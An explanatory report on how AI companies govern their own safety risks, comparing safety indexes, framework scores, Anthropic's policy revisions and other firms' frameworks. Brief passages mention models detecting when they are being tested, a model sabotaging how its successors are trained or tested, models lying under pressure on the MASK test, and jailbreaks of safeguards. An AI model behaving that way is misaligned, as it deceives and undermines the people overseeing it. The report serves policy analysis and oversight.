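# Why AI companies' self-governance varies in quality, and how to judge it

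## What AI self-governance is and why its quality differs between companies

AI self-governance is the rules, staff, tests and decisions a company uses to manage the risks of its own AI when no law requires it to. These risks range from everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, to catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Several governments have begun to legislate, but the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) still write most of the rules, run most of the tests and interpret the results themselves.

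They do this with very different degrees of care. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, grades nine companies from A to F. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for sharing information ranged from B+ to D-. On preparing for the most extreme risks, the highest grade was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

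A narrower study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, 2025), had similar results. It scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks' provisions for each criterion would score 54%, so most companies have not adopted the better rules that already exist.

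### What there is to judge, and who judges it

A company usually writes its policy first. The policy lists the dangers the company watches for and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Some policies also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if those safeguards are not ready. The company then has to test whether a model has reached a threshold. Some tests are fixed sets of tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

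A test result has no effect until someone acts on it, so it matters who can approve a release, who can delay it, and who can overrule them. The company also needs staff with the time and money to do the work. It reports to the public mainly through system cards, which are published with a model and describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It may also invite outside reviewers to test its models or audit its practices.

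People judge a company's self-governance for different reasons. Regulators want to know whether the company meets its obligations, and investors want to know what liabilities it is building up. Customers who build products on another company's model inherit the model's faults. Board members can demand internal documents, but they depend on managers to tell them which ones to ask for. Journalists rely on documents and on people willing to talk to them. Apart from board members, nearly all of these people start with what the company has chosen to publish.

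### Scope, rigour and implementation

People mix up three things when they call a company's self-governance good or bad. Scope is which systems, risks and stages of development the rules cover. A policy that applies to public releases but not to models the company uses only internally has a gap in scope, however strict it is about releases. Rigour is how precise the rules are, how strong the required evidence is, and whether a bad result has consequences. Implementation is what the company does, as distinct from what its documents say.

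A company's self-governance can be good in one respect and poor in another. In the SaferAI assessment, Google DeepMind's framework had the widest scope, as the only one to cover all four risk areas the assessors looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. But the framework says that the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) "may be updated if deemed necessary", which commits it to very little, and its provisions on governance scored 12%, below the median of 20%. xAI showed more rigour on paper than in implementation. It shared the top mark, 75%, for what its framework promises to disclose about risks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released its Grok 4 model without a system card, despite having committed to share evaluation results.

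A high score for a company's framework is therefore weak evidence about how the company behaves. It is also only partial evidence that the framework is rigorous, because SaferAI checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company can define a threshold very precisely but set it so high that a dangerous model falls below it.

### Cost, and harm that falls on others

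Safety work takes money and time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, lists data curation, testing and research into social effects as part of this work. It notes that safety sometimes also means a worse or slower product, as when a maker of self-driving cars caps their speed. A careful company may also lose the advantage of being first to market, or turn down a lucrative product.

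Preventing harm also has a benefit, but the company gets only part of it. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as the buyers. AI can also harm many people outside the transaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts, gives the example of people whose likeness ends up in AI-made sexual images. If neither the courts nor the market makes the developer pay for such harm, the developer has too little reason to prevent it.

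Competition makes this worse, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that startups face added pressure because they can lose their investors' backing if they miss growth targets, and that the struggle to survive lowers their care about rare, extreme harms even further below the efficient level.

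If cost weakens self-governance, we would expect companies to drop expensive safeguards first, especially those that delay a launch, and to keep cheap ones such as publishing principles. We would expect them to test for less time when a rival is about to release something, and to protect paying customers from harm better than they protect strangers. Their policies would also contain competitor-linked clauses, which make a safeguard depend on what rival companies do.

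Some of this has happened. Reviewers for the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios, and a pause is about the most expensive promise a developer can make. The pattern fits but isn't conclusive, because a company can also drop a promise it has come to think was a mistake. Anthropic published long reasons when it removed the promise to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

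Askell and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the theory, which is its assumption that being first is a large advantage. In many industries, latecomers do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where that is true, companies gain less by rushing and should feel less pressure to cut back on safety.

### Outsiders who cannot see inside

Buyers mostly cannot tell a safe AI model from an unsafe one. If they could, they might pay more for the safe one, which would cover the cost of making it safe. Economists call this information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows much more than the other. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each owner knows the quality of their own car. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell,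 so the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner. If buyers value any car at one and a half times what its owner does, they will pay only three quarters of *p* for the average car, which is less than the asking price. No cars sell at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

The market for AI has not collapsed. Customers can see whether a model writes good code but not how safe it is, so money is more likely to flow to the qualities they can see. Akerlof's other observation applies more directly: when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to all sellers as a group rather than to the one who supplied it. A careful developer therefore pays the whole cost of improving the reputation of AI in general.

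Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, and the law often lets them. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article from around 2019, Katyal describes how companies' ownership of algorithms shields them from scrutiny, even in court.

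Where this is the main problem, we would expect companies to concentrate their effort on what outsiders can see. They would publish polished policies and good scores on public tests, but little information about training data, internal use and what happens after release. They would treat buyers who have a contractual right to inspect better than they treat the public, and mandatory disclosure would change what they do as well as what they publish.

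The recent record on disclosure is poor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks a transparency index of leading developers. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The largest gaps were in disclosure about training data, computing resources and effects after release. Companies that disclose less are not necessarily less careful, but less disclosure makes careless companies harder to identify.

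### Rules that nobody enforces

Even a well-informed outsider may have no power to act. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders must be able to observe the conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand reasons for it and impose consequences. Rost judges that the US Food and Drug Administration passes this test for medical devices. It reviews evidence before sale, keeps a public database of problems and can order recalls. By contrast, under their voluntary commitments, AI laboratories define what counts as safe, test themselves and interpret the results. Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgement, but few people would dispute this contrast.

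Sociologists call what tends to follow decoupling, which means adopting a formal policy while leaving everyday practice largely unchanged. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because society expects them, and that having them brings legitimacy whether or not they work. When the procedures get in the way of daily work, strict inspection would expose the mismatch, so organisations keep inspection light and goals vague, and let staff resolve problems informally. Outside bodies often take the formal structure at face value.

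Decoupling can happen without anyone being cynical. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an early study based on 25 interviews with people doing ethics work in technology companies, found that colleagues mostly welcomed their aims. But the companies had not changed how they were organised, and the ethics workers had to rely on persuasion and diplomacy. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, adds that decoupling can start at the bottom of a company as well as the top, when individuals have unclear roles and performance targets that reward something else.

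Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations in one industry will look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice, and this fits AI self-governance well. An observer should also expect companies to break promises that nobody checks more often than promises that somebody does, and to prefer reviewers who can only advise over reviewers who can stop something.

The safety frameworks partly support this. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for describing how the company decides whether to release a model, but seven scored zero on internal audit, which would check whether anyone follows that procedure. However, overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, so the frameworks differ considerably on paper too. They share a general form and many topics, but their commitments vary widely.

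All of these pressures can produce the same failure, such as Grok 4's missing system card. xAI might have cut the work short to release sooner, which would suggest cost was the reason, or it might have done the work and kept the results private. Either way, it broke a promise that no outside body could enforce. The choice of remedy depends on which happened, because a disclosure rule can make a company publish results it already has but does much less if the tests were never run.

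### Other explanations

Cost, secrecy and weak review have rivals, and a fair judge should try these before blaming incentives.

Company size is the most obvious reason for the differences. According to figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), fewer than half of organisations monitor the AI systems they have in use, and only 9% of small firms do. In Stanford's survey of businesses, the leading obstacles to responsible AI were gaps in knowledge (59%) and budget (48%), which presumably affect small firms most. Companies that neglect responsible AI because nobody would notice are unlikely to say so in a survey. Among the companies with safety frameworks, though, size explains little. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% each, far behind the much smaller Anthropic and behind Abu Dhabi's G42, at 24%. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, so the comparison with G42 may be less reliable.

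The science of testing is also immature. Models can do well on a test and badly in use, and they can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A company cannot be blamed for failing to use a method that does not exist, and the SaferAI scores help to show where this explanation applies. A company that combined every peer's best provisions for analysing and evaluating risk would still score only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this well. On governance, the same combination would score 75%, but the median score is 20%. Audit functions and risk committees have existed in banking for decades, so immature science does not justify going without them.

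The type of product matters too. When a company publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can run and modify the model, and the company can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. A company that sells only to businesses faces different dangers from one with a consumer chatbot. If product type is the real cause of differences in governance, companies with similar products should have similar safeguards, and a low score may partly reflect criteria that don't suit the product.

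National law should lead companies in the same country to govern themselves similarly, and to change their practices when the law changes. In Stanford's survey, only 12% of organisations reported that no regulation influenced their responsible AI work, down from 17% a year earlier. But the three failing companies in the 2026 index come from the United States, China and Europe, one each. Regulation also doesn't guarantee that companies follow through. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release, even though the regulator has real power in that field.

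The remaining explanation is the convictions of the people in charge. Askell and colleagues argue that companies consist of people who care about what their products do, and that motives other than profit usually favour caution. Signs of conviction would include a company keeping a costly safeguard when its rivals do not, or changing its practices soon after a change of leadership. In the latest index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Neither company's size or home country changed enough to account for that, so management's choices are a more likely explanation. But rankings also move when other companies improve or graders change their criteria, and conviction is the hardest explanation for an outsider to check.

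### The voluntary instruments since 2023

Self-governance has developed around voluntary texts, most of them sponsored by governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists the main early ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers those of 2025.

| Year | Instrument | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance from the US standards agency for any organisation |
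| 2023 | White House commitments | Promises by 15 AI companies to the US government |
| 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's own safety framework, an early model for others |
| 2023 | G7 and Canadian codes of conduct | Voluntary codes for developers of advanced AI |
| 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Promises at the AI Seoul Summit, including one to publish a safety framework |
| 2025 | Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework | The G7's common format for companies' reports on their practices |
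| 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | A code that developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
| 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | China's guidance on AI risks |
| 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | A new set of voluntary commitments; the name is the administration's term for AI in general |

SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks that companies published under the Seoul promise. Six other companies that made the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues counted.

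## Reading a company's written safety policy

A safety framework can run to twenty pages, and a footnote or the choice of a verb can change what it commits the company to. Six questions pick out the parts that matter most:

1. Which models and risks does the policy cover, and does it cover models that only the company's own staff use?
2. How does the company define each capability threshold?
3. What must the company do when a model crosses one?
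4. Who decides whether a model has crossed it, and whether work can go on?
5. What lets the company depart from its own rule?
6. How can the company amend the policy?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a good one to practise on, because the company keeps old versions online with a log of changes. It was published in September 2023 and was the first of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI. Version 2.2 applied from May 2025 until 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), a complete rewrite, replaced it. Four amendments followed within five months. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on its policy page on 2 December.

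### Models and risks covered

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research, and it kept cyberattacks under "active assessment". Version 3.0 dropped the thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons and all mention of cyber operations. It added the risk of sabotage, in which a model with wide access inside an AI company manipulates how its successors are trained or tested. Anthropic gave no reason for the removals, but Williams and Freund suggest it may now think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. A reader worried about cyberattacks has to look for Anthropic's rules on them in its other documents.

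Models used only inside the company are easy to overlook. A developer can use its strongest model for its own research well before releasing it, and thieves can steal an unreleased model. Version 3.0 deals with this through Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall danger from the company's models and explains why the company went ahead with them. It covers every public model, plus any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. At a minimum, that includes internal models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Williams and Freund consider this a real improvement and note that no other frontier company explains such decisions in a structured way.

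The coverage still has gaps. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a new internal model is significantly riskier than those already analysed, but the model may have been in use for some time by then. The scope has also narrowed since February. Under version 3.0, an internal model could qualify because of any of the policy's risks. Under version 3.4, only sabotage and automated research count, so a model that was more dangerous only because it could help someone make biological weapons would fall outside the rule until its release. Such a model could be stolen before then, even if Anthropic thinks its own staff are unlikely to misuse it.

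### How the company defines a threshold

A useful test of a threshold is whether two informed people with the same evidence would agree that a model had crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard such agreement is to achieve.

Version 2.2 had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and a higher one, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold and defined it as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Two weeks before this change, Anthropic (2026) had reported in its policy log that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have required the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk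 of a model pursuing goals of its own. However, Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on sabotage risk without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

Readers then pointed out that the new definition could mean two things: twice as much progress, or twice as productive researchers. Anthropic chose the former in version 3.1 and revised the definition again in version 3.4. A model, or a set of models, can now meet the threshold in either of two ways:

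- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

"Double" here means making two normal years of progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than the 18-fold gain a casual reader might expect. The definition also leaves out an important case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays level. Anthropic does not count this as dramatic acceleration.

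Even people with good access to the evidence have struggled to apply the definition. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report along with extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

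On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had reported that this model did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the definition counts expected progress as well as observed progress. Including expected progress is sensible, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, but it makes the decision depend on forecasts, some of which Anthropic has kept private. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone following a listed company's safety policy should also read its securities filings.

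The biological threshold also changed. In version 3.0, the test for novel weapons was whether a model could significantly help a team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the test has been whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to make a weapon with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19's. The new test sets a lower bar for harm but requires a more capable model. A model that greatly helped such a team without replacing the specialist would not meet it. An amendment like this can be stricter in one way and looser in another, which readers would not learn from a summary that calls it a clarification.

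Some of the vagueness comes from the state of the science. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced version 3.0 that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing these tests does not show the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

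### What the company must do at the threshold

In version 2.2, Anthropic presented the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, which separates the safeguards it plans to put in place whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

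For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keep protections at least as strong as those it already had, including classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), limits on who can get exemptions, and security controls against theft. For sabotage, it commits only to describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. For automated research, it commits to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems search for threats, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, stronger internal efforts to break its safeguards, and Risk Reports with external review. The automated research commitments now apply because Anthropic has declared that threshold met, although Zinner notes that the company is still "evaluating the implications".

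The industry recommendations are much harder to meet. At the same threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. The recommendations describe results, while Anthropic's own commitments at this threshold are mostly activities, and a company can carry out every one of them and still have a dangerous model.

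Security is one example of this change. The research organisation RAND has published a scale of security levels for model weights, and level 4 is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed to a standard of this kind for more capable models. In version 3.0, level 4 appears only among the industry recommendations. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, so the change weakened a promise about future security. Version 2.2 had also narrowed the existing security standard, which no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. That amendment took effect in the same month that Anthropic activated the standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that outsiders bypassing its safeguards were a bigger danger.

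The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, partly replaces the lost promises. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments", but it reports its progress and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October it completed another goal about three months early. That goal was to have an internal method for bypassing its safeguards against biological weapons that does at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Readers can follow these specific goals, which is more than most frameworks offer, but Anthropic itself chose the October goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

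### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors.

The board and the trust must explicitly approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This is a good rule, because a company in a careless industry could use that argument to justify almost anything. However, the executives who want to go ahead also decide how much their case relies on it.

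### What lets the company depart from its rule

An escape clause in a footnote made version 2.2's promise to pause weaker than it looked. In the original 2023 clause, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this so that Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also make the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle.

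Many readers had missed this, and Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's rewrite, similarly writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he says it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself.

Version 3.0 moved the link to competitors into an appendix and reversed its direction. Previously, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them in three situations:

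- If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of safety, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

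The appendix requires no delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. That is roughly the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy, and the one in which a pause would set it back most. A clear lead will also be rare. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but the company was always free to do so.

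### How the company can change the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. It does not have to give notice or invite comment, and nobody outside the company has to agree. Every commitment in the policy, including the promise to pause, therefore lasts only as long as the board wants it to.

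The log of changes is still valuable, because many companies replace the old document and leave outsiders to find the differences themselves. Small amendments are worth reading closely, since some strengthen oversight and others weaken it. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 cut the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely, but the policy also relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

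### Whether the rewrite was justified

Anthropic's main argument is that safety is a collective action problem, where each company would be better off if all of them were careful but loses out by being careful alone. The danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. The company adds that ambiguous test results make it hard to persuade others to act, that the US government has prioritized competitiveness, and that no company can reach the highest security levels by itself. RAND describes its security level 5 as "currently not possible". Anthropic says that defining its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

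Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite but became more positive after studying it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise to pause, and fallen behind when it did. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency instead, which they think is the best option. They also point out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences of admitting it would have been so severe.

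They list nearly as many concerns. Dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because such a release will now attract less criticism. A real pause would also have been a credible warning, and might have pushed governments and rivals to act. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact, and it guarantees external review only in narrow circumstances.

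The disagreement is about whether the companies that overtook Anthropic would be more dangerous than Anthropic, and whether a pause would lead others to pause too. Nobody can observe either in advance. The collective-action argument is fairly strong for safeguards that would make a company fall behind its competitors. It doesn't explain as well why Anthropic left out commitments that would not have put it far behind. For example, Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before the release of models above a certain level of ability.

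Anthropic has since slowed down, though no rule required it to. Lotz reports that the company delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). It will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for a slower pace. The delay counts against the view that Anthropic dropped its promise simply to avoid ever having to slow down for safety. But the company chose the delay's length and timing, and nobody outside it could have required either.

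### Other companies' frameworks

The same questions reveal large differences between OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). The table describes these editions. The provisions on pausing are worth checking against the latest texts, since the 2026 AI Safety Index found that three of the four companies had weakened or dropped theirs.

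| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Malicious use, loss of control |
| Models used only internally | Covers significant internal agents | Covers large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research | Limits staff access to high-risk models | Sets its criteria for deployment |
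| Threshold | "High" if a model amplifies existing routes to severe harm, "critical" if it opens new ones | A "critical capability level" for each risk | Whether a model significantly helps with, or uniquely enables, a listed catastrophe | Rates of unsafe or dishonest answers in tests |
| Consequence | Safeguards before release; at "critical", during development too | A reviewed safety case before release, and stronger security | No release at high risk; development stops at critical risk | Deployment only if the rates are low enough |
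| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body | Senior managers | Staff who "own" particular risks |

xAI has the most precise thresholds. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, so a precise threshold can still be a very weak one. These figures also measure how a model behaves in a test, and reveal little about what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

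Clauses that depend on what competitors do are also common. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind says, less specifically, that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which rules out any catastrophe people could already cause with another company's model.

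OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because it requires a public acknowledgement, which would alert outsiders. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the other conditions. If several companies have clauses that let them relax their safeguards in response to the least careful one, a single reckless release could lower standards across the industry without any company breaking its written policy.

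Some developers have published no framework. GovAI's count of twelve published frameworks in March 2026 suggests that Mistral, Zhipu AI and the other four companies behind on their Seoul promise still had none. DeepSeek had none either, though unlike those six it broke no public promise, because it never made the Seoul one. Outsiders know equally little about what any of the seven would do with a dangerous model.

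### What the scores add

The SaferAI assessment by Stelling and colleagues scores companies' written safety policies on four groups of criteria: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the whole process.

Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, such as a maximum yearly probability of an accident that kills a given number of people. Almost none specified the level of ability at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for dangers not already on their lists. The lack of a risk limit is arguably the most serious gap, because without one nobody can say whether a safeguard is good enough. Aviation and nuclear regulators use such limits, but they can base them on long accident records, which AI developers don't have.

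Such scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% came before version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the company's promise to pause but added Risk Reports with an overall assessment of risk. The new text could score higher or lower, depending on how much weight the assessors gave each change.

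## Checking what a company did against what it promised

Checking whether a company kept a promise to protect children or empower safety teams requires first deciding what would count as keeping it. AI companies made both commitments, among others, to the White House in 2023, in a three-page document that sets no conditions for success. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues turned that document into a test and applied it to all 16 companies that had signed by 2024. Their evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still worth copying.

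### Turning a promise into a yes-or-no question

The commitments had eight parts: red-teaming, sharing information about risks, securing model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-made content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change. Wang and colleagues split these into 30 actions, each in the document's own words, and wrote criteria for scoring each one yes or no. For example, only Google and Inflection got a yes for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required a company to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

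Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and action, giving a source and a quotation for each verdict. They agreed on 363 (76%) and settled the rest with their colleagues. They disagreed mainly because the promises were vague and the companies' documents varied so much in detail.

Some promises are too vague to check well, even with criteria. Meta got a yes for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it, so a company could get a yes for a single partnership.

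Bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) had the same problem. In 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman as saying that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the promise but excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). He also said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI's programme as including them, citing a 2023 OpenAI page. When informed people disagree like this about the same programme, readers need to see the exact evidence behind each verdict.

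The weighting also affects how companies rank. Each of the 30 actions is worth one point, so public reporting, which has seven actions, counts three and a half times as much as rewarding outside reports, which has two. This puts Google (77%) ahead of Microsoft (73%), but weighting the eight promises equally puts Microsoft (74%) ahead of Google (72%). Neither order is wrong, so a company that advertises its rank is relying on someone's choice of weights.

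### Scoring one promise

The companies promised to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". To get a yes, a company had to show that only authorised staff who needed the weights could access them. Limits on access to data or code did not count.

| Company | What the researchers found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A service that manages staff access to sensitive resources, including weights | Yes |
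| Google | Controls that give access only to staff with a business need | Yes |
| Microsoft | Access controls on its AI technology, with a log of requests | Yes |
| Palantir | Not a frontier developer, as far as the researchers knew | Yes, by default |
| Anthropic | Access management tools, but no specific mention of weights | No |
| Cohere | Limits on access to cloud systems and other sensitive tools | No |
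| Inflection | Limits on access to data and code | No |
| IBM | Related services for clients, but no clear statement that it uses them for its own models | No |
| Meta | An intention to detect insider threats, but no evidence of having done so | No |
| Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No relevant evidence | No |

The researchers did not apply the rule quite evenly. Their recorded reasons for passing Google and Microsoft don't mention weights, yet they rejected a Cohere statement that doesn't mention them either. A stricter scorer might have passed only OpenAI. Anthropic's failure is also a poor guide to its overall security, since it was the only company to show it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

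The average score across all 30 actions was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Of the eight promises, companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% in the published abstract and 11 companies scoring zero. The full text also gives an average of 23%, which is the result if Palantir gets full marks for this promise, which doesn't apply to it, instead of none.

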